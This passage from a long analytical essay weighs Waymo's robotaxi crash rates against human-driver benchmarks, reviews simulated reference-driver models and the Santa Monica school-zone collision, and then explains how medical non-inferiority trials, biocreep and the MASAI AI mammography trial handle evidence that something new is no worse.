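| Secondary, after an initial collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |

The figure for intersections has been stable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) also found a 96% reduction when the fleet had driven only 56.7 million miles. It found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers.

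Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's crashes, but would make up only about a sixth at human rates. In most of them another driver probably ran into the robotaxi, and a car waiting at a red light can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the second difference could be due to chance.

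Robotaxis do not seem to provoke these crashes often by braking suddenly. If they did, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars, and there is no sign of this. Smoother braking might still prevent some of the 88 crashes.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern in federal data from several companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang relied on data on which part of each vehicle made contact, because the written descriptions come from the companies and can mislead. A language model that read the descriptions identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car struck the other vehicle according to the contact data.

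### Empty cars and new cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to a customer is empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of crashes with driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human-driven cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injuries.

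Whether to correct for empty cars depends on what we want to measure. Having no one in the car can prevent an injury, so it counts as a benefit if we are measuring how much harm the fleet does, but it isn't evidence of how well the car drives.

Counting crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids the problem, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is also 82% lower than the human rate, at 0.29 per million miles compared with 1.61. This result also doesn't rely on the correction for unreported human crashes, so it is probably the best single piece of evidence that the cars drive better than average.

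Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are new. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing a robotaxi full of safety features with a population that includes twenty-year-old cars, young drivers and drunk ones. However, the age of the cars seems to matter little. When the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models.

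### Better than a careful driver?

A more serious problem is that Waymo's benchmark represents everyone who drives locally, careful or not. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a fleet "safe", and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard".

The British legal standard is a careful driver, but Waymo publishes no crash rate for careful drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The same person may be attentive on the way to work and half asleep on the way back. Waymo compares its cars with a simulated attentive driver, but only in particular situations.

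We can still make a rough comparison between Waymo's cars and careful drivers. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues cite Goodall's estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. This would lower Waymo's benchmark from 3.77 to 2.51, and its cars would have 73% fewer injury crashes than careful drivers. If careful drivers were three times as safe as average, the top of the range estimated earlier from American road deaths, the benchmark would be 1.26 and the reduction 47%.

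Waymo's cars therefore probably beat careful drivers too, but the evidence is weaker than it is for average drivers. If we start from the IIHS human rate of 1.49 and assume that careful drivers are three times as safe, their rate is 0.50, which is lower than Waymo's 0.67. This result requires two pessimistic assumptions, but neither is absurd.

### What can the mileage show about deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may not be enough to show whether a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, the probability of this record is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A rate above about 3/n would make the record less than 5% likely, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

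Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

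The IIHS study shows that a short record without fatal crashes is weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, which by the rule of three means a rate below 6 per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 2.2. (This rate is double Kalra and Paddock's figure partly because it leaves out freeways and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record.

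Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The company does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its three or so crashes with serious injury or death include any fatal ones, so there have probably been between zero and three. With the IIHS human rate of 2.2 as a rough benchmark, the possibilities are:

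| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles | Shown to be below 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over this distance. Even two would therefore leave the matter open, whoever caused them.

A fleet could be better at avoiding minor crashes than fatal ones, so deaths may not fall by as much as injuries do. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that fatal crashes are more likely than minor ones to involve a single vehicle, oncoming traffic, or a pedestrian or cyclist. The 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death is a better guide to deaths, because these crashes are more like fatal ones.

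### Other fleets and new software

Nobody can repeat Waymo's calculation for its competitors, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox, but these counts can't be converted to crash rates without mileage. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage, but Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that legislation on self-driving cars has stalled in Congress.

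Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of the rate. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But the mix can't show which group crashes less often, since a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The sample is also limited because most of its driverless crashes were Waymo's.

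Koopman points out that Waymo's good record may not even carry over to its own next software update. The company pools results from all its software versions, so its totals would be slow to reveal a problem. If an update had doubled the injury rate over the latest 10 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.69 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still round to 82%. Separate results for each version would reveal more but would be noisier. Over those 10 million miles, there would have been about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, barely enough to distinguish the update's effect from chance.

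## Can a computer model stand in for a careful driver?

Engineers can use simulation to test a software update before it is driven on public roads. They recreate a dangerous situation on a computer and run it once with the automated car and once with a simulated human driver. Waymo used these tests before it removed the human from the driver's seat in Phoenix and San Francisco, and has since used them to evaluate new software (Waymo, 2022).

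A reference driver model simulates a careful human driver. The crash rate of careful drivers is not available, so engineers use the model to calculate what such a driver would do in a particular situation. They can also test situations that a fleet might not encounter for years.

Regulators can use the same method to classify crashes as preventable or unpreventable. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, it was preventable and the automated car should avoid it too; otherwise, it was unpreventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas et al., 2022) explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane, contains two models for this purpose. Regulators would excuse crashes that real people avoid if the simulated driver reacted too slowly, and would hold the car to a standard that no human meets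 if it reacted too quickly.

### What happens when a car cuts in

The regulation's models cover three situations: the car ahead brakes hard, the car ahead changes lane and reveals something slow or stationary, or a car from the next lane cuts in. For a car cutting in, the first model works like this:

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its lane without any response.
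2. Once it leaves this zone, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver can brake.
4. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds, and otherwise waits until it is.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop. The driver never steers.

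Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) moves quickly into its lane. To avoid a collision, the simulated driver has to slow to 20 m/s before the gap runs out:

```
Closing speed:                            30 − 20 = 10 m/s
Gap used up before braking starts:        10 × 1.15 = 11.5 m
Gap used up while braking builds up:      ≈ 5.5 m
Gap used up at full braking:              ≈ 3.9 m
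Gap needed:                               ≈ 21 m
```

If the other car leaves its zone 25 metres ahead, the simulated driver avoids it with about 4 metres to spare, so a collision is preventable. At 15 metres, the simulated driver hits it, so the collision is unpreventable.

This is very precise for a standard of conduct. Anyone with the right software can apply it and get the same answer, which nobody could do with the words "competent and careful". But the precision doesn't make the simulated driver careful. Its fixed delay of 1.15 seconds is an obvious weakness. In that time, a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 metres, but one swerving at 1.5 m/s moves 1.7 metres, or roughly half a lane. An attentive person would presumably react faster to the swerve.

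The second model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree. It first checks whether the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car has passed. It then compares the gap with two distances, one that leaves room for comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and a shorter one that leaves room only for hard braking at 6 m/s². As the gap shrinks from the longer distance to the shorter one, the danger rises from 0 to 1 and the simulated driver brakes harder. The UNECE text gives this driver a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and no wandering zone for cars cutting in, so a slight sideways movement can make the driver brake.

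### Testing the models on real near-crashes

Both models had been in the regulation for some time before anyone published a test of them on real emergencies. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested them on 38 near-crashes recorded in the United States by SHRP2, a project that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower car cut in, and the volunteer braked suddenly and avoided it.

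The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from the video, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model take over. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Volunteers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the volunteer | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

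The first model braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. In all three of its crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay should cause problems. A regulator who relied on this model would count all three crashes as unpreventable, although three volunteers had prevented them.

The volunteers' perfect record is partly due to selection, because the researchers used only near-crashes. The effect must be small, though, since only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes. The researchers also left out events involving distraction, which is fair when the model is meant to represent an attentive driver. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were probably no safer than average. A model of a careful driver should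 do at least as well as the volunteers did.

It is harder to judge whether the second model is too cautious. It brakes 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers in the SHRP2 near-crash data. But SHRP2 researchers found most near-crashes by looking for hard braking or swerving, so the data largely leave out drivers who saw trouble coming and slowed down early. Those may well be the most careful drivers, so the 0.7-second difference is weak evidence that the model is too cautious.

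The second model braked more than two seconds before the volunteer in five events, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. When Mattas and colleagues applied it to recordings of ordinary traffic on German motorways, it often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking. A regulator who relied on it might classify a crash as preventable only because the simulated driver had already slowed for a car that drifted harmlessly within its lane. A car that drove like this would also annoy its passengers and might surprise the driver behind.

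Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement, and suggest making the response depend on how urgent the situation is. The regulation does not seem to include these changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists the January 2023 version, whose models the researchers tested, as the newest. OICA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal by the international carmakers' association, is about reporting incidents.

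### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's own model, NIEON, has no fixed delay. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, meaning someone sober who is always looking at the danger. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that nobody drives like this all the time.

In NIEON, response time depends on how quickly a surprise develops. For example, you might expect an oncoming car to wait before turning left across your path, but it creeps forward and then commits to the turn. People take longer to respond when the change from the first hint to unmistakable danger takes longer. Waymo fitted a straight line to this relationship, using data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. After the response time has passed, the simulated driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and can also swerve.

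Moving the line up or down makes the simulated driver slower or faster, much like choosing a different percentile of the population. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses a faster benchmark driver for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, than for conflicts with vehicles. That seems sensible, but it means Waymo is judging how much safety to demand of its own product.

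In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They replaced drivers who had to respond to someone else's mistake with a simulated Waymo car. The car needed emergency braking or steering in 16 cases and avoided a collision in 12. NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road, avoided a collision in 10. Across these 16 cases, Waymo's car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

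A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The six cases where at least one of the two crashed are stronger evidence, because the risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's car in all six. If the two were equally good, this would happen only once in 64 tries. In three of those cases, the simulated human had not even started to brake or swerve before the impact. Still, Waymo developed both its car and the simulated human and ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

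The larger limitation is that NIEON takes over Waymo's car at the moment the conflict begins, so it starts with that car's speed and position. This isolates the emergency response, which the researchers wanted to measure, but leaves out everything a good driver does to avoid emergencies. Scanlon and colleagues count 36 crashes that the responding driver could have avoided, and in 20 of them the Waymo car's ordinary driving was enough to prevent the emergency. NIEON gets the same credit as Waymo for these 20, so they can't be used to compare how carefully the two drive.

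Inheriting the car's speed can also put the simulated human at a disadvantage. In one fatal Chandler crash, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit. The Waymo car approached at the limit, and NIEON inherited that speed. Although NIEON models a perfectly attentive driver, its simulated impact was slightly more dangerous than the real one because it started from a higher speed.

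### A more human model

In 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person starts to react, while ReD also models how they choose between braking and swerving and how they change their mind as the situation develops.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The simulated driver constantly predicts where the other car might go, and favours predictions in which that car obeys the rules of the road. When the current plan starts to look bad, for example because a collision is becoming likely, a measure of surprise builds up. Once this measure passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. Moving the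 foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 seconds.

The researchers tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency: a car braking ahead and an oncoming car veering into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a third kind, in which a car turns right from a side road without giving way. This is a much better test than checking a model against the data used to build it.

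ReD behaved much like people in a driving simulator, with 26 people in each of two versions of the test. Its median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of theirs. Like them, it usually avoided a car that started from a standstill and often hit one that came through without stopping. But its reaction times varied less than theirs, because one set of parameters cannot represent the differences between people.

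The results for the oncoming car raise a harder question. When it veered in at a medium angle, most of the people in the simulator crashed, because they could not tell where it was going. ReD crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, this fell to 52%, and when they removed the uncertainty from its predictions, it stopped crashing. They kept the limitations because people have them. (The version without uncertainty was also lucky, since its early swerve would have been a mistake if the other car had turned back.)

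This makes ReD a better model of people, but not necessarily of what the law should expect of them. Waymo presents it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark", but the participants it imitates seem to have been ordinary drivers, and about one in ten of those who faced the car that didn't stop showed no noticeable reaction before crashing. The gap between ordinary and careful drivers may be small in a simulated emergency, since most participants are sober and watching the road. It is probably much larger in the minutes before an emergency, when a careful driver slows down and keeps a longer distance.

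Waymo claims that ReD can also model this kind of anticipation. That may be true, but the paper compares the model with human data only in emergencies that have already begun. Schumann and colleagues also note that the model does not realistically represent how drivers perceive something moving across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and that situations with several hidden road users need more work.

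### The collision in Santa Monica

A crash of this kind happened on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), in March.

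At about 8:30 in the morning, on a dry road, five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

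Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the actual impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the hypothetical one, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed.

Waymo attributed the 14 mph figure to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming it. The model was almost certainly NIEON, because the description of the driver matches NIEON, Waymo had not yet announced ReD, and ReD's perception was not designed for a pedestrian crossing from the side.

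A rough calculation suggests why the simulated human slowed less than Waymo's car. If both brake equally hard, at around 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.1 metres and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the difference in a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its car started braking about a quarter of a second before an attentive person would have. This is quite believable, since a machine doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals.

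### Would a careful driver have been going 17 mph?

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Waymo's comparison cannot show whether the car was cautious enough, because NIEON was given the car's own speed of 17 mph. Koopman told Axios, in *Robot vs. human*, that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off early enough to avoid a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

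The published speeds show how much the approach mattered. At a given braking force, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds:

```
Waymo's car, 17 to 6 mph:           17² − 6²  = 253
Stopping completely from 15 mph:    15²       = 225
Simulated human, 17 to 14 mph:      17² − 14² =  93
Stopping completely from 9.6 mph:   9.6²      ≈  92
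```

If the Waymo car had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and had braked just as hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before it reached the girl. To stop in time, the simulated human would have had to approach at about 10 mph, or somewhat faster if we allow for the shorter distance a slower car covers before its driver reacts. The real margin may have been wider, because the girl came from the car's left and was hit by its right side. She was nearly out of its path, and a slower car would have given her more time.

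This does not prove that 17 mph was careless. The car was already 8 mph below the limit, and with hindsight, almost any collision with a pedestrian looks avoidable at a lower speed. A driver who slowed enough to rule out every such collision would have to crawl past every parked car. To judge Waymo fairly, someone would have to decide what speed counts as careful on such a street without knowing that a child was about to run out.

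Scanlon and colleagues recognise that a second reference model could be used to evaluate how drivers behave before a conflict. Engineers have rules for this behaviour, such as the safe-distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but these aren't evidence of what careful people do. Researchers could largely establish what a careful driver does outside a school by measuring how fast people pass queues of cars at drop-off time, then choosing a speed from the cautious end of the range. If careful drivers typically pass at 20 mph, Waymo's comparison understates its advantage, but if they pass at 10 mph, an attentive human might not have hit the girl at all.

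Neither federal agency appears to have published final findings. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, but unlike outsiders, its investigators have video from the car and from a school security camera. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has urged Waymo to release its video, partly because it might show what the girl was doing before she disappeared behind the SUV. If she was visible then, a careful driver might have begun to slow down before the point where Waymo's comparison starts.

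## How do medical trials show that something new is no worse?

A short driving record with no clear rise in injuries is poor evidence that a software update is harmless. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new treatment with an old one.

Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 100 patients with a dangerous infection and the standard drug to another 100. Twelve die on the new drug and eight on the standard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 fewer deaths per 100 patients on the new drug to about 12 more. That range includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the new drug could still be much worse. If failing to find a difference counted as success, a company could get a bad drug approved by running a very small trial, because small trials often miss real differences.

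### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority trial starts from the assumption that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, and the company has to disprove it:

```
To disprove:   C − T ≥ M   (the new treatment is worse by the margin or more)
To show:       C − T < M   (if it is worse at all, it is by less than the margin)
```

The new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for C − T lies below the margin, M. C is the benefit of the standard treatment, or control, such as the percentage of patients who survive, and T is the benefit of the new treatment. Under this test, a small trial hurts the company, because its wide interval will probably include M. If the margin were 5 deaths per 100 patients, the infection trial would fail, since its interval extends to 12.

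### How much may a new drug lose?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a two-step method for choosing the margin in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The first step is to determine M1, the whole effect that the control can be relied on to have compared with a placebo (a dummy treatment). The second is to choose M2, the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept.

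In an invented example, 11.2% of heart attack patients in past trials died on placebo and 8.0% died on a drug, a reduction of 3.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 3.9. M1 is 2.5 points, the cautious end of this interval. If a new drug is less than 2.5 points worse than this one, it must be better than placebo. But a drug that barely beats placebo would be a poor substitute, so doctors require the new drug to keep at least half of the 2.5-point effect, which sets M2 at 1.25 points.

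Now a company compares its new drug with the standard one, with 10,000 patients in each group, and 8.0% die on the standard drug. These are some possible results:

| Deaths on the new drug | Difference in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) | Better than the standard drug |
| 8.0% | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) | Non-inferior |
| 8.4% | 0.4 (−0.4 to 1.2) | Non-inferior |
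| 9.0% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) | Fail: works, but may lose too much |
| 10.0% | 2.0 (1.2 to 2.8) | Fail: may not work at all |

A non-inferior drug can be worse than the standard one. If the trial had 40,000 patients in each group and 8.8% died on the new drug, the confidence interval for the increase in the death rate would run from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. The trial would show that the new drug is worse, but the drug would still pass. FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial only rarely supports calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar".

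FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that the control, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. Halving the lower bound gave a margin of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a loss of that size, and FDA approved the drug.

The choice of half is partly about cost, because smaller margins require larger trials. To have a 90% chance of passing when the two drugs are equally good, the invented trial needs about 2,500 patients per group with a margin of 2.5 points, 9,900 with 1.25 and 40,000 with 0.625. FDA acknowledges that large heart trials rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the older drug's effect, even where a stricter margin would be medically reasonable, because the trials would be too big to run. EMA's draft guideline is stricter. If no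 feasible trial can rule out an important loss of effect, EMA wants companies to admit this instead of picking a margin they can achieve.

EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, argued in comments on FDA's draft guidance that meeting M1 should be enough, because M2 is subjective and meeting M1 already shows that the drug works. FDA kept M2 in the final version without the new definition industry wanted, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

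EFSPI is right that no calculation can determine how many extra deaths are acceptable. But if M1 were the only limit, a new drug could pass after losing nearly all of a benefit so important that researchers consider it unethical to give patients a placebo. FDA compromises by being strict about M1 and somewhat flexible about M2. It might accept a trial that rules out a loss of 52% when the plan was to rule out 50%, but it would rarely accept one that fails to rule out a loss as large as M1.

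### Does the old drug still work?

The new trial usually has no placebo group, so M1 depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the control still works as well as it did in past trials. Suppose hospital care has improved so much that deaths from heart attacks have fallen by two-thirds, with or without the drug. The standard drug now lowers the death rate from 3.7% to 2.7%, or by about 1.1 points before rounding. A new drug with no effect would be 1.1 points worse than the standard drug, which is within the 1.25-point margin, so it would probably pass a large enough trial.

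Similarly, death rates in the placebo groups of streptokinase trials fell over the years, so a fixed margin in percentage points was no longer safe. The FDA therefore switched to ratios for later drugs of this kind. The tenecteplase trial had to show that the death rate was less than 1.14 times the rate on the control, and the upper confidence limit for that ratio was 1.104. A ratio solves the problem if a drug continues to prevent the same share of deaths, but not if the drug itself stops working, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant.

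The trial also needs assay sensitivity, which is the ability to detect a difference if there is one. If many patients in both groups forget their pills or never had the disease, the two drugs will seem similar however different they are. In an ordinary trial, the company has a strong reason to avoid such problems because they make a good drug look useless, but in a non-inferiority trial they can make a bad drug look good. The FDA has recognised in its rules since 1985 that similar results can mean either that "both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

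*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if even 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The result is similar in the invented heart trial. If the new drug is really 1.25 points worse and a tenth of each group switches, the difference shrinks to 1.0 point and the chance of passing rises to about 9%.

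For depression, pain and some other conditions, even well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo. FDA cautions that non-inferiority trials may be uninformative in such cases. The best check is to add a third group on placebo, which can show directly whether the control works. EMA thinks this may be justified when a disease is short-lived or progresses slowly, so that delaying treatment does no lasting harm.

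### Can small losses add up?

Suppose the standard heart drug really prevents 2.5 deaths per 100 patients. Companies test each new drug against the one approved just before it, always with a margin of 1.25 points and 10,000 patients per group. A drug that is 0.5 points worse than its predecessor has about an even chance of passing. After five such approvals, nothing is left:

```
Deaths prevented per 100 patients:   2.5 → 2.0 → 1.5 → 1.0 → 0.5 → 0
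```

Every trial succeeded, yet the fifth new drug is no better than placebo. Researchers call this biocreep. Recalculating the margin each time as half of the latest drug's effect would slow the decline, but if each new drug were as much worse as the margin allowed, four approvals would still leave only a sixteenth of the original benefit. A better remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the same proven one, as *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends. No new drug could then be more than 1.25 points worse than the original. This works only while the original is still good treatment, because once something better is available, giving patients the old drug may be unethical.

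There is little sign that biocreep has happened on a large scale. In *New Drug Approval* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American agencies for Congress, examined 175 applications for new drugs from 2002 to 2009. Forty-three included non-inferiority trials, and FDA approved 18 of these drugs mainly on the basis of those trials. GAO found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). This is only weak evidence against it, because biocreep takes several generations of drugs and a review of 18 approvals over eight years could easily miss it.

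Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked at 63 registered trials with results. On average the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones, so they concluded that a general decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 trials and calculated the probability that a treatment that passed was truly worse than the control, even if only by a trivial amount. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse. If only half are, the average probability is 36%. The better-than-expected results in the 2011 study suggest that the second assumption is closer to the truth.

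Simulations give a better idea of when biocreep becomes likely. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Each new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect. They counted a drug as ineffective if it was at best barely better than placebo.

- When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6% of the series approved an ineffective drug, and in most scenarios almost none did.
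- When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, the figure reached 16%.
- It reached 23% when, in addition, the new drugs entering trials were on average slightly weaker than the current standard.

Biocreep therefore seems to be a small risk as long as constancy holds, but a trial without a placebo group can't check constancy directly. Overestimating the first drug's effect also made later mistakes more likely, because every margin in the series depended on that estimate.

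### What Europe plans to change

EMA's draft would replace two guidelines from 2000 and 2005. It separates the claim that a new drug is better than placebo from the claim that it is not much worse than the existing drug. Showing that the new drug keeps a fixed share of the existing drug's effect can support the first claim, but it is not enough for the second. If the existing drug saves 40 patients in 100, a new drug that keeps half of that effect saves only 20, a loss few doctors would accept.

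The EMA draft is also stricter than FDA about expected advantages. FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with, for example, fewer side effects. EMA would not let a company widen the margin because of advantages it only assumes when planning the trial. The company would have to demonstrate them, and regulators could then weigh them against any loss of effectiveness.

Other changes would require companies to plan in advance how to assess assay sensitivity, including by comparing the control group's results with those of past trials. Companies should also generally not limit the analysis to patients who followed the protocol, a common practice that can make the groups less comparable. If a trial fails to show that a drug is better, the company could rarely claim afterwards that the trial had shown non-inferiority.

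The new guideline is not final. The consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and in August EMA still listed the document as a draft.

### AI in breast cancer screening

Researchers also use non-inferiority trials to test AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening. The AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and it helped them detect cancers.

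The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without:

```
Ratio:             1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88
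95% interval:      0.65 to 1.18
Margin of 20%:     ratio must be below 1.20   → passes
No difference:     ratio of 1.00              → inside the interval
```

The whole interval lies below 1.20, so screening with AI was non-inferior. To show that it was better, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

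The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By a rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20, and the trial would have failed even though the AI group still had fewer interval cancers. The margin was this narrow mainly because interval cancers are rare, which makes the confidence interval wide even with 106,000 women.

Other results favour AI more clearly. Screening caught a statistically significantly larger share of cancers with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms. However, a programme can also catch a larger share of cancers by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so the interval cancer rate is a more reliable measure of benefit.

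MASAI tested AI together with radiologists, so it does not show that AI could replace them. At least one radiologist read every scan, unlike in tests that compare a language model alone with doctors. The same AI system would also be compared with a different baseline in a country where only one radiologist normally reads each scan.

### Is it right to accept a possible loss?

Researchers run non-inferiority trials because it would be wrong to deny seriously ill patients an effective treatment. It seems odd, then, to approve a drug that may lose almost half of that treatment's benefit. If 100,000 people a year took the hypothetical heart drug, it could be approved even if it led to nearly 1,250 more deaths a year than the existing treatment. FDA's guidance cites a 1995 policy that a new therapy for a life-threatening disease must be as effective as approved alternatives. A margin that allows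 a heart drug to lose half of the benefit is hard to reconcile with that policy.

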